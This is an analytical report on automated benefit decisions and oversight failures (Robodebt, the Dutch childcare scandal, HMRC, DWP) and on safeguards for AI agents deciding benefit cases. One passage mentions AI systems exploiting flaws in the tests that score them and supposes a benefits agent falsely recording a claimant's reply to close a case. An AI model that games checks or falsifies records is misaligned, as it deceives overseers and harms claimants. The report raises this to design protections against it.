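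Some of the requests are dishonest. In Brazil, people have used AI-generated medical certificates to seek disability benefits. But in most cases the people were acting in good faith, and many may be asking for money they were always entitled to. Schmitz and colleagues expect the greatest near-term risk in services that are worth a lot to claimants and hard to apply for. Many benefits fit that description, and governments often budget on the assumption that some eligible people will never claim them.

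More appeals could also help an agency find its own mistakes. If the people who never answered Robodebt's letters had used an AI assistant to understand and dispute their debts, the department would have faced far more challenges in the first few weeks. But if an agency constantly receives many weak appeals, it will have more trouble noticing a sudden rise in justified ones.

Governments can respond by suppressing demand or by adding capacity. To suppress demand, they can charge fees, require appointments in person, limit requests per person, close online channels, or make a successful claim worth less. Australia, for example, considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. To add capacity, governments can hire people, redesign the service or use AI to process requests. They introduced AI tools in 25% of the 84 cases, added friction in 17% and made small design changes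 in 15%.

Schmitz and colleagues expect that friction would stop most surges, and worry that governments will choose it for that reason. A fee takes weeks to introduce, while a new computer system can take years. But fees and appointments mostly deter poor people and those who struggle with technology, the same people AI help could benefit most. A company that files claims for profit can pay the fee and pass it on.

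They recommend that governments find out which services are most exposed, determine which responses are legal, and build digital identity checks into the services at greatest risk. An identity check lets an agency limit repeated requests from the same person and fill in details it already has. It can also shut out people without the right documents or a smartphone, so those people need another way to apply.

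An agency should also ask why people are appealing. Suppose it can decide 1,000 appeals a week, and AI help raises the number filed from 900 to 1,300, so the backlog grows by 300 a week. If one coding fault causes 500 of those appeals, correcting it will cut the number to 800 without deterring anyone. A fee that deterred 300 people would also stop the backlog growing, but it would leave the fault in place.

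### Which limits to replace

The cap on harmful decisions deserves a deliberate replacement whenever an agency introduces or changes a process. The agency can calculate it by turning the earlier formula round:

V = H ÷ (e × w)

where H is the number of wrong decisions it could put right without leaving people in hardship for long. An agency that could repair 500 cases, fears that half its decisions may be wrong and needs ten weeks to find out should start with 100 a week. If a random sample then puts the error rate at 5%, it can go up to 1,000. A cap that nobody ever raises would bring back the old backlog and leave real overpayments uncollected.

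Staff objections also need a formal replacement. An agency could let any two experienced employees pause one kind of adverse decision by submitting a real case that they believe shows a common fault. An official outside the program would have five working days to answer in writing. If the official answers that the policy is lawful and the decisions are sound, work would resume. For old debts, a week's pause would cost the state very little. The agency would also have to keep enough experienced people working on real cases to notice such faults, even once software can handle most cases.

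Slow approvals, unanswered phones and forms that few people can complete resulted from scarce resources and were not safeguards, so agencies have no reason to recreate them when AI makes claiming easier. If a government cannot afford to pay everyone who qualifies, it should ask legislators to change the benefit openly instead of letting difficult forms keep people away.

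## How the failures escaped oversight

Colleen Taylor's managers could ignore her warnings because she had no power over Robodebt. Government lawyers, Cabinet ministers, tribunal members and the Commonwealth Ombudsman had some power over it, and all had a chance to examine it before the end of 2017, but the government still relied on averaging until November 2019. Checks at this level can protect far more people than checks on individual cases, such as calls to employers, because a single binding ruling against averaging would have prevented all the false debts it caused.

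### The legal advice of 2014

Two Australian departments shared responsibility for benefits. Human Services ran Centrelink and devised Robodebt, while Social Services handled welfare policy and legislation. Officials from both met in October 2014, without an agenda or minutes, and the Social Services officials disliked the idea. According to the Attorney-General's Department, Social Services' lawyers advised that a debt based on averaging income "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

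Social Services did not pass this advice on at the time. SBS reports that Human Services asked for legal advice three times in 2015 but never asked directly whether averaging was lawful.

In January 2015 Social Services raised its objection in comments on a brief that Human Services was writing for Scott Morrison, the social services minister. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, asked two of his staff for a reply. All three later accepted that it did not sensibly answer the legal point, and Withnell seems never to have sent it. Instead, he rewrote the brief without the words "smoothing", "averaging" or "apportioning", and without any mention of changing the law.

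The version Morrison signed on 20 February stated that the scheme needed new legislation, but a reader could easily miss that averaging was the reason.

### What the Cabinet proposal left out

The proposal that went to Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee on 25 March 2015 no longer mentioned averaging, and it stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". Ministers who had not followed the earlier drafts had no reason to suspect a legal problem.

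The royal commission considered who had meant to mislead them and reached different conclusions about different people:

| Person | Finding about the Cabinet proposal |
|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Deliberately acted to mislead Cabinet |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Knew the proposal was misleading and chose to stay silent |
| Malisa Golightly, deputy head of Human Services | Knew the proposal was misleading |
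| Two of Withnell's staff, who helped change the wording | No finding that they intended to mislead |
| Serena Wilson, deputy head of Social Services | Did not know averaging would go ahead, but avoided asking too closely |
| Scott Morrison, social services minister | Allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to make an obvious inquiry |
| Marise Payne, human services minister | Was entitled to rely on the assurance in the proposal |

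The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) reached a narrower conclusion about Withnell. It found that he had deliberately told two Social Services officials that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew averaging was central to it. The report did not find that he meant to mislead Cabinet, because his staff might by then have persuaded him that the scheme needed no new law.

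According to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*, Withnell had claimed that staff would investigate cases by hand and use averaging only as a last resort. By Human Services' own figures, it did not have enough staff to do this. It expected 867,000 reviews over three years, or 289,000 a year, but could investigate fewer than 30,000 a year by hand. The software would have to handle about nine cases in ten, and would have to use averaging whenever people did not supply details of their pay. A Finance Department official with both figures could have easily found the problem by comparing them. The royal commission recommended that departments document the assumptions behind such savings and give them to Finance to test.

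Morrison's part remains in dispute. In his *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), Morrison argued that the anti-corruption investigation had cleared him of misleading Cabinet. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), the investigation found that he had not acted corruptly and blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to notice the misleading advice. This is more lenient than the royal commission's view, but both findings can be right, because a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

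The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that budget proposals include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation. Each proposal would also have to state whether it needs new legislation, and whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal practice, had reviewed and agreed with any advice. Attaching the advice would help whether officials are dishonest or mistaken, because ministers could read it. A rule against lying would not have stopped the officials who changed the Robodebt proposal if they sincerely believed that averaging was legal. The anti-corruption investigators thought that independent legal advice would very likely have prevented Cabinet from approving Robodebt without a change in the law.

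### Why tribunal rulings did not stop averaging

People could appeal Robodebt debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace Centrelink's decision with its own. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who had sat on social security tribunals for decades, ruled in several cases that income averaging could not establish a debt. Other members reached similar conclusions. The department accepted the rulings in those cases but continued to average other people's income.

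The tribunal did not publish its first-instance decisions on social security, partly to protect claimants' privacy. A claimant in Perth therefore could not know that someone in Sydney had won with the same argument. The department did not appeal its losses. An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's upper level, which published its decisions, and perhaps then to the Federal Court, whose ruling would have bound the department.

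An agency that doubts its legal position has a financial reason not to challenge rulings against it. Suppose it has raised 100,000 false debts of A$2,000 each. If 1% of people appeal and 80% of them win, the agency gives up A$1.6 million and can still pursue the other A$198.4 million. If it challenges one of those rulings in a higher court and loses, it may have to give up the full A$200 million. On these figures, a challenge makes financial sense only if the agency is more than 99% sure of winning.

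These corrections can also make the system look accurate. An auditor who sees 800 successful appeals against 100,000 debts may conclude that the agency makes a mistake in fewer than 1% of cases, even if every debt is false. The tribunal members may not see the pattern either, because each hears only a few cases.

The department also avoided a court ruling in the *Masterton* case. According to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022), a government solicitor advised the department in March 2019 that the scheme was probably unlawful, and it then dropped the debt that year. The scheme continued for months after the advice.

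The royal commission recommended publishing first-instance rulings that contain significant conclusions of law or affect policy. It also recommended that the departments identify such rulings and alert senior officials to them. These remedies would make the problem visible, but an agency could still read a ruling, accept defeat in that case and change nothing else. A stricter rule would give the agency a few months either to appeal a ruling on a point of law or to apply it to everyone in the same position. One eccentric tribunal member could then cause a lot of work, but the agency could prevent that by appealing.

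### The Ombudsman's investigation

The Ombudsman began investigating Robodebt in early 2017, when complaints were at their height, and asked both departments for information.

Serena Wilson left the 2014 legal advice out of Social Services' first reply, on 23 February. In its second reply, on 1 March, Social Services claimed that Human Services had changed how it planned to use averaging, that Social Services therefore no longer thought the scheme needed a new law, and that the 2014 advice was about a different proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Wilson knew all three claims were misleading.

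In January, the acting head of Human Services had asked for legal advice on averaging. The department had been using it on a large scale since July 2015 without any internal or external advice on whether it was lawful. Its lawyers could find only weak arguments that it was lawful. The royal commission found that Campbell told officials to stop working on the request because she was concerned that the Ombudsman might discover the scheme was unlawful. Anti-corruption investigators later examined her conduct and found no corruption.

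The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 criticised the department's letters and telephone service, but accepted that the debts were accurate given the information the department held. The investigators examined the software's rules without establishing whether those rules were lawful. An evaluator would make the same mistake by checking Colorado's benefit decisions against the state's faulty code rather than against the law.

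The Ombudsman could have been more sceptical, since it was already public knowledge that the department was averaging yearly income. An investigator could have found the error by checking the department's figures against one seasonal worker's payslips, without seeing the 2014 advice. But the Ombudsman would have found it much harder to accept the department's account if the investigators had known from the start that government lawyers doubted it.

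Social Services' lawyers wrote a new advice that September. *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) reports that their department wanted the advice to justify averaging when people were questioning whether it was lawful. This is a poor way to use lawyers, because a department that asks for the best argument for its position may get one even if the position is wrong.

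### Reports and advice that nobody finalised

Human Services also hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers in 2017 to help fix Robodebt's practical problems. The consultants prepared a critical report, but the government never formally received it. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services draft advice that averaging could not lawfully establish a debt, but the department did not ask for a final version.

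Draft legal advice can be useful because it gives lawyers a chance to correct any misunderstanding of the facts. But officials can leave unwelcome advice in draft so they can say they never received a final opinion. If consultants keep their report instead of delivering it, outsiders may not know to ask for it.

The royal commission proposed that a department have three months from receiving draft legal advice to get it finalised or record why it had decided not to. An official could still invent a reason, but an investigator would have a dated document with someone's name on it.

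The delay in stopping Robodebt affected many people. The royal commission thought that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by the beginning of 2017. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 online reviews before 2017 and 928,751 under the successor programmes. About four in five reviews therefore took place after the government should have stopped, although not every review used averaging or led to a debt.

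### The Dutch legal memo

A lawyer inside the Dutch tax authority also recognized early that it had wronged parents. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser on benefits, wrote a memo about parents whose childcare allowance the authority had stopped because it suspected their childminding agency of fraud. She concluded that the authority had acted reprehensibly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in late 2020.

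In August 2017, after investigating the treatment of about 230 of these families, the Dutch National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion and also recommended compensation. The Ombudsman had no power to make the government pay, and the first payments came more than two years later. In Australia, by contrast, deception kept the Ombudsman from finding the central fault in Robodebt.

Parents who asked for their files received pages with large sections blacked out, and Parliament received late and incomplete answers to its questions. The 2020 parliamentary inquiry considered this failure to provide information one reason the injustice lasted so long.

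People outside the administration exposed the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The lawyer Eva González Pérez represented many parents who had used her husband's childminding agency, so she could see that the authority was treating them all alike, whereas a judge with a single file saw only one family with missing receipts. Two members of parliament, Renske Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt, kept asking questions, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws obtained internal documents. Their work took years and depended on the persistence of a few people.

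In 2021 the Dutch government began publishing the internal notes behind ministers' decisions when it sends proposals to Parliament. This resembles attaching legal advice to an Australian Cabinet proposal. The Dutch practice would probably not have exposed Palmen's memo, though, because she sent it to managers in the tax authority, well below the level the publication rules cover, and it did not lead to a decision by a minister.

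### How HMRC changed a scheme after its pilot

Nobody has found that HMRC deceived anyone about its child benefit checks, and it noticed the problem within about ten weeks. The scheme had also passed a formal approval process, in which a cross-government board chaired jointly by the Cabinet Office and the Treasury reviewed the use of travel data before the pilot and again before the wider rollout.

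The order of events made the second review much less useful. HMRC staff decided in May 2025 to drop the early payroll check. In June, HMRC asked the board to approve the wider rollout based on the pilot's good results, and it got final approval in July. But the pilot had included the payroll check, so its results were evidence about a process HMRC no longer intended to use.

The National Audit Office found that HMRC had to tell the board about changes it made during the pilot, but not afterwards. HMRC regarded the later changes as internal matters. The board told the auditors that it would expect to hear about major changes, but its job was to consider whether sharing the data was legal, necessary and secure. It left the treatment of claimants to HMRC.

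HMRC had not appointed a Senior Responsible Owner, the official who answers for a British government project from start to finish, and no committee had to approve the move from the pilot to the full scheme. Staff could therefore drop a check without persuading anyone who would have to answer for the results.

HMRC's performance figures made the harm hard to see. They covered the number of matches, suspected and confirmed fraud, and the losses prevented. An eligible family left without its child benefit appeared only as an enquiry that had not found fraud. HMRC tracked complaints, but only as a total for all its child benefit checks, and that total did not rise. It saw calls from parents increase, but had expected this as it opened more enquiries.

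It also missed that the Home Office's search had accidentally changed from covering one year to covering five, because the share of claimants who matched stayed about the same even though the matches no longer meant the same thing. Reading a few dozen matched records each week would have been a better test, since a reader would soon have found a holiday from 2021, outside the intended one-year period.

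In January 2026 HMRC gave responsibility for the process to a directorate that works on improving customer service, and a group led by a director now oversees child benefit checks. The board now asks agencies once a year whether they have changed anything. A yearly check may be too slow, because HMRC opened all 23,794 enquiries in three months. The board could instead approve a scheme on condition that the agency keeps the steps the pilot relied on, and require it to seek approval again before removing one.

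### Why several checks failed together

A government with four separate checks might expect to catch most serious mistakes. If each has a 50% chance of finding a fault and they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.5⁴ = 94%

But if all four reviewers rely on the same document, and the fault is visible in only half of such documents, the chance that they miss it is still 50%. Adding a fifth reviewer who reads the same document doesn't lower that chance.

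Robodebt's checks were closer to the second case. Payne relied on the assurance in the Cabinet proposal. Christian Porter, the social services minister in early 2017, trusted the process that had produced it, though the royal commission found he did not know what the proposal said about averaging. Alan Tudge, the human services minister at the time, believed Cabinet's decision bound him. The Ombudsman relied on the departments' description of the scheme. HMRC's board similarly relied on a pilot without knowing the process had changed.

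A reviewer therefore needs direct access to some evidence that the agency has not prepared for the review. A minister can read the lawyers' advice, an auditor can open a random sample of files, and an ombudsman can ask frontline staff what they do when someone does not reply. Asking staff would have been easy in 2017, because Taylor had already written down what was wrong.

### Which remedies governments have adopted

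The Australian government has implemented the royal commission's recommendations at different speeds. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* states that the government has implemented those on the budget process and dealing with the Ombudsman.

| Failure | Remedy | Status by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet did not see the legal advice | Attach it, and state whether the proposal needs a new law | Implemented |
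| Departments left unwelcome advice in draft | Finalise it within three months, or record why not | Accepted in 2023, in full or in principle |
| Tribunal rulings stayed unpublished | Publish those with significant legal conclusions or effects on policy | Required of the new tribunal that opened in October 2024 |
| No body monitored the system of review as a whole | Bring back the Administrative Review Council, an expert advisory body | Restored under the same 2024 law |
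| Departments misled the Ombudsman | Give officials a legal duty to help investigations, and keep a log of communications | Implemented |
| HMRC changed its process without telling the board | Ask agencies to declare changes | Annual check introduced |
| HMRC did not measure harm to claimants | Track claimants' experience alongside fraud | Recommended by the National Audit Office in June 2026 |

An official who answers only the exact question the Ombudsman asks can conceal a document without lying. The royal commission recommended a duty to use "best endeavours" to assist the Ombudsman, which would require officials to volunteer documents that the investigator does not know about. It also recommended that a department's legal division oversee its replies. This would give a second person a chance to notice an omission, though it would help less if the department's lawyers also wanted to conceal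 it.

The anti-corruption investigators thought that the reforms already in place should prevent similar corrupt conduct, and they made no recommendations. They may be right about deliberate deception, but the reforms are less likely to prevent an honest misunderstanding like the one behind the employment department's automatic cancellations. The rules on budget proposals might not have caught that mistake, because the software was already in use when the law changed.

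The Ombudsman did find that fault in 2025 and questioned the legal basis of the aged-care algorithm in 2026. Both investigations examined the law more closely than the 2017 one, which suggests that this check has improved, although other things may explain the difference. Australia still lacks a general law on automated decisions. Chaney (2026), an independent member of parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation that March in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*.

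### Discipline and prosecution

The royal commission named people for further investigation in a sealed chapter and sent parts of it to the police, the public service commissioner, a law society and other bodies. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission reported that 12 of the 16 officials it had investigated had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. It had no power to penalise those who had already left. The royal commission had recommended a law allowing formal declarations against former officials.

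The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate, as Open Forum's *Learning the lessons from “robodebt”* recounts. It opened an investigation in April 2025 and published its findings on 11 March 2026. It found that Withnell engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading Social Services in 2015, and that Wilson did so by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no serious corrupt conduct by Campbell, Morrison, the Human Services chief lawyer Annette Musolino or the Social Services official Catherine Halbert.

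The investigators did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. Both had made important admissions under questioning. Wilson, for instance, accepted that she had probably left out the 2014 advice. The law does not allow prosecutors to use those answers against them in a criminal trial, and the investigators thought the remaining evidence could not establish an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

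This protection helps an inquiry that can compel people to answer learn much more, because they know that their answers cannot be used to convict them. Without it, the public might never have found out how the legal advice disappeared. But it also makes prosecution less likely, even when an inquiry establishes what happened. The day after the findings came out, the attorney-general told Parliament that all the investigations arising from the royal commission were complete. Felicity de Somerville, who had A$11,500 taken from her bank account by Centrelink in 2017, called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

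Dutch prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, mainly because Dutch law gives state bodies immunity when they carry out public tasks.

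## What must survive when AI agents make the decisions

Investigators could compel Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson to explain what they had known about averaging. If they asked an AI agent why it had raised a debt, they would get a fluent answer that might have little to do with how it reached the decision. An agency that lets an AI agent make such decisions therefore needs protections that work before anyone loses money.

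### What governments were using in late 2026

According to Britain's public statements, AI selects cases and helps staff, while officials or older rule-based software make the decisions. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes. In its Targeted Case Reviews, staff check whether existing claims are correct. In November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing a model to choose claims for review. DWP says staff will make all the decisions.

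Better selection of claims for review could spare many people with correct claims the trouble of a review. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024-25 were incorrect. If a model raised that rate to 40%, DWP could find 1,000 incorrect claims while reviewing 1,500 correct ones instead of 4,000.

But people can lose money in a review even if staff make every decision, because DWP can stop their payments if they don't respond to requests for documents such as bank statements. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) is the first empirical study of these reviews and draws on interviews with 22 claimants. Bennett and colleagues expect the scheme to reach millions of people.

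By October 2025 DWP had deployed one machine-learning model and was developing or testing four more. The deployed model scores requests for advances, which people can ask for while they wait for their first Universal Credit payment. DWP paid new claimants 1.4 million advances in 2024-25, worth £0.8 billion, according to its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that staff rejected about 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years, which saved less than £5 million.

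Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud* reports that the model was three times as good as manual sampling at finding high-risk requests, but disproportionately referred older claimants and people from outside the UK. False alarms matter because people who ask for an advance probably have little else to live on while staff review their requests. DWP also used to suspend payments automatically when its fraud detector flagged an account, but Big Issue reported that it had dropped that policy by January 2024 after complaints from claimants and politicians.

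In October 2026 a member of Parliament asked DWP how many claims its models had referred for investigation, and how the results differed between groups. The reply in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) was that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it contained no figures. This is consistent with the November test, because a case review is not formally a fraud investigation and a member of staff may handle the claim between the model and the investigators. The distinction makes little difference to a claimant who has to find four months of bank statements.

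DWP has been more cautious with language models. In April 2026 it was not using generative AI to help people directly with their claims (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The following month, a proposed assistant for DWP caseworkers won £50,000 of technical support in a civil service competition (Horton, *DWP benefits AI tool wins Civil Service innovation challenge*, 2026). The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation* (2026) also found that DWP was using AI to keep child maintenance payments flowing and to produce training materials. Nevada's tool for unemployment appeals goes further than any of these because it recommends the outcome, which a person then reviews.

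DWP automates some decisions, but it told Parliament in January 2026 that it does not use AI to decide who can access its services (Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026)). However, Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* reports that the British register of government algorithms had only 125 entries, and that the department responsible knew some were missing. The absence of AI agents from public records is therefore weak evidence that no agency is using one.

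### What agents change

An agent can cheaply read payslips, search several databases and write to an employer. This weakens the main excuse for Robodebt, that the department could not afford to investigate every discrepancy. In the earlier example, the old Australian process cost an average of A$76 a case. Suppose an agent can read a file for A$1, contact the person for A$3 and get an employer's records for A$30. The average would fall to about A$12, and checking all 300,000 discrepancies in a year would cost A$3.6 million instead of A$22.8 million.

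An agent still can't force an employer to reply, or recover the payroll records of a company that closed five years ago. But it can request information from claimants with almost no work for agency staff. A caseworker who had to read every bank statement had some reason not to request too many, whereas an agent can send a 73-question form to everyone. Agencies should therefore make agents search the government's own records before contacting a claimant.

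Errors may also become more alike. Two caseworkers who misunderstand a rule will often misunderstand it differently, but copies of the same model will tend to make the same mistake in every office. A second AI system helps as a check only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

An agency can measure how often an AI agent and its checker make the same mistakes by giving both 1,000 cases with known answers. Suppose the agent gets 50 wrong and the checker, working alone, gets 100 wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong in about five cases, and the checker would catch 45 of the agent's 50 mistakes. If they are both wrong in 40 cases, the checker catches only ten. Models from different companies may share fewer errors, but the agency has to test that too.

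An agent can also give a convincing reason that did not determine its decision. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that this is a general weakness of explanations made after the event. They use a separate method to approximate what a model did, and a small change in the input can alter the explanation even when the result stays the same. So a claimant who disproves the explanation may not have disproved the basis of the decision. An agent might flag Joan Pickett because her file resembles those of past debtors, then write that her October wages were too high. The agency can test that explanation by rerunning the case without the October payslip. If the agent still finds a debt, the payslip was not the reason.

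Finally, an agent may try to get around a restriction. AI systems trained to complete tasks have often exploited flaws in the tests that score them instead of doing the work as intended.

Similarly, a benefits agent that has to finish a case might falsely record a claimant's reply if the software requires one to proceed. A system that lets only the mail room enter replies is a stronger safeguard than an instruction not to falsify them.

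### Which protections an agent can run

An agent can do much of the work behind each protection, but it should not control the mechanism that stops a wrongful decision.

| Protection | Work an agent may do | What a person or separate system must control | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Search payrolls, read payslips, ask employers | A store of original documents that the agent cannot edit | Include forged and contradictory payslips |
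| Proof by the agency | Match evidence to each month | Fixed code that calculates the debt and rejects months without evidence | Remove the payroll records and see whether the case closes |
| Notice before loss | Draft and translate letters, phone people | A payment system that blocks any cut until the reply period ends | Ask recipients what the letter accuses them of |
| Override | Summarise the file | An official who can read the originals and change the result | Plant cases with known errors |
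| Volume limits | Forecast the caseload | A counter that blocks new adverse cases at the cap | Try to exceed the cap |
| Precedent from appeals | Find cases that a ruling may affect | An independent tribunal, and lawyers who apply its rulings | Pick an old ruling and ask for every affected case |
| Staff who can object | Look for similar faults in other files | Staff with power to pause decisions, and an outside official who must answer | Submit a realistic fault and time the response |

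An agent's check provides independent evidence only if it uses a source other than the one that raised the suspicion. An agent that reads the same annual tax record three times still has only one piece of evidence. If the agent contacts an employer, it should save the actual reply, because without it no later reviewer could find a mistake in the agent's summary.

Because the agency must prove a debt, its AI agents need to be able to leave a question unanswered, which agents often can't do. Designers will probably measure an agent built to complete cases by how many it completes. The agency should therefore count "not proved" as a completed case. Otherwise, the measure will reward agents for filling gaps with estimates, as Robodebt's software did. Fixed code should calculate the amount, because programmers can test it against the law and the reasons in the notice will then be the facts that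 produced the debt.

Notice requires the agency to know that the claimant received and understood it. An AI agent can help a lot by phoning her in her own language or trying another address when a letter comes back. But if the agent tries to persuade her that she owes money, she may confirm an annual figure without realising what it will lead to, as some Robodebt recipients did. The agency should record these calls and have people listen to a sample.

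An official who can override the agent should read at least one original document before seeing the agent's summary, because the summary is likely to be well written and may encourage automation bias. A volume cap matters more with an agent than with staff because a faulty agent could open thousands of cases overnight, before anyone arrives at work. The cap should cover all copies of the agent together.

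AI agents could make appeal rulings much more useful by finding other people affected by the same error. In New Zealand, staff had to review 51,000 files one by one to find out whose payments the ministry had wrongly suspended. An agent could search that many files quickly and produce a list that staff could check by sampling. When a tribunal rules against a method such as averaging, the agency would then have little excuse for correcting only the case of the claimant who appealed. A lawyer would still have to decide how far the ruling reaches, because an agent that interpreted it too narrowly would leave people out of every search.

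Staff objections are the hardest protection to reproduce. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that a bureaucracy benefits from employing people with different moral outlooks, who correct one another, question instructions and sometimes blow the whistle. Widespread use of AI could reduce this variety and make it harder for an agency to resist extreme policies. An agency could have one AI agent criticise another, which would probably catch some faults, but the critic would lack Colleen Taylor's experience of how officers used to check a case. Schmitz and Bryson want agencies to keep enough employees to preserve knowledge and cope with crises.

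### One income discrepancy from start to finish

Suppose Pickett receives $700 in food benefits a month from July to December. She declared $18,000 in wages from January to June, but a federal record shows $21,000 for the year. The AI agent opens an enquiry and saves both figures, the date of the match, and the version of its model. It has no access to the payment system, so her benefits continue.

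The agent first searches records the state already holds. Employers report wages to state unemployment agencies every quarter, and these reports show she earned the extra $3,000 between October and December. They do not show which month, so the agent asks the fruit packer for its payroll and saves the original reply.

If the employer answers that it typed the wrong Social Security number and paid the money to someone else, the agent closes the file without contacting Pickett. It records the reason, because the employer may have made the same mistake with other workers. If the employer does not reply, an official can use the agency's legal powers to demand the records, and the agent can ask Pickett. If neither produces evidence of when she earned the money, the file is closed as unproved.

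Even if the payroll shows that Pickett earned the $3,000 in October, she may still owe nothing. Some SNAP households have to report extra income between renewals only if it takes them above a threshold, so the software has to check which rule applied to her. If she had no duty to report the wages, the file closes. If the official rate or the household details are in dispute, a caseworker has to resolve the dispute before the case continues.

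Suppose she did have to report them. The agent drafts a notice that gives the month, the amount, the evidence and the rule, and an official approves it. Pickett has 30 days to answer, and the system records how the notice reached her. If it comes back undelivered, the 30-day period pauses while the agent looks for a current address.

She might reply that she reported the job by phone. The agent can search the call records, and if it finds the call, the agency has good evidence that she did not deceive anyone, even if she still has to repay the overpayment. Whether or not it finds the call, the agent must not make a finding of fraud. Such a finding requires a separate accusation, an official's assessment of her intent, and a chance for her to contest the accusation at a hearing.

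If she accepts the October figure, fixed code calculates the debt. Under a simplified version of the SNAP formula, each dollar of income reduces the benefit by 30 cents. Her October wages would have reduced it by $900, more than the $700 she received, so she owes the full $700. If the agency had averaged her yearly income, it would have assigned her $1,750 in each of the six months and charged her $525 a month, for a total of $3,150.

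A named official then compares the payroll with the calculation and signs the decision. The second notice tells Pickett how to appeal, and the system blocks collection until the appeal deadline has passed or a hearing officer has ruled. If she appeals, she and her lawyer get the original match, the payroll, both notices, the calculation and a log of everything the agent did. An official can check the debt without relying on the agent's account of it, even if the agent wrote most of the file.

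### Software that checks the stated reasons

Before the official signs, another program could check whether the reasons in Pickett's notice satisfy the law. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built such a program for CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. OpenAI's o1, a language model, translated the benefit rules into logical statements, each labelled with the provision it came from, and then translated the agency's reasons in the same way. A program called a solver then checked whether the statements contradicted one another.

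One of their cases concerned a man in San Diego whose food benefits the county had decided to end in July 2020. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, for a total of $2,678.41, above the $2,082 limit used in the test. Someone had told him that the unemployment benefits would not count as income. He appealed in time to keep his food benefits until the decision, although he might have to repay them. The county was right, and the solver confirmed that the county's reason was consistent with the rules. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the reason, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the income rule.

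Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tested 50 real appeal cases in this way, along with 50 copies in which they had reversed the outcome. The program was 97.7% accurate at telling consistent reasons from contradictory ones. All of its errors were in cases about students.

The program was less good at identifying the relevant provision. Its F1 score, which combines the share of the right provisions it finds with the share of its listed provisions that are right, ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship, out of a maximum of 1. Its lists consistently included the right provision, so it lost marks mostly by listing others as well. If it always found the right one, a score of 0.51 means that only about a third of the provisions it listed were correct. A lawyer could still use such a list to find the problem faster.

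The accuracy figure is weak evidence of how the program would handle an agency's real mistakes. A notice that someone is eligible because her income is too high obviously contradicts itself, and agencies rarely make that error. Robodebt's debts would be a harder test. If averaging credits Pickett with $1,750 a month and a notice says this exceeds the limit, the reason is consistent with the income rule, but the income is wrong. The same language model translates the law and the notice, so it may mistranslate them in the same way.

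Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that their rules do not cover all of the law, that some legal standards need judgement, and that nobody has tried the program in a working agency. A contradiction also shows only that the stated reason fails, and the person may still be ineligible for another reason. An agency could still use the program to stop badly reasoned notices before they go out, but should first test it on notices that tribunals have found unlawful.

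Leonelli proposes building the reasoning into the system from the start. Experts would draw up a Bayesian network, a map of facts such as income and residence that shows how each affects the probability of the others. A language model would extract the facts from documents, and the network would check them for conflicts, ask the model to look again if necessary, and calculate the result. A claimant could then dispute a particular fact or link. Leonelli illustrates this with a benefits case but has not tested it, and says translating ordinary language into the network is an unsolved problem. Probabilities would help an agency decide which files to check, but they are less suitable for setting a debt, because the agency cannot work out what Pickett earned in October from a 70% chance that she worked that month.

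### Explanations, testing and human decisions

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, is more hopeful about AI because it could help courts and the public understand government decisions. Governments need expertise to handle complicated problems, but that expertise makes their decisions harder for outsiders to follow. Lawmakers and courts have responded by requiring more records and procedures, which have themselves become hard to understand. A recent American review of an air pollution standard took three years to change one number, involved 700,000 public comments and produced a 200-page introduction. AI could translate such records into plain language, reveal the assumptions that matter and let judges question the evidence directly.

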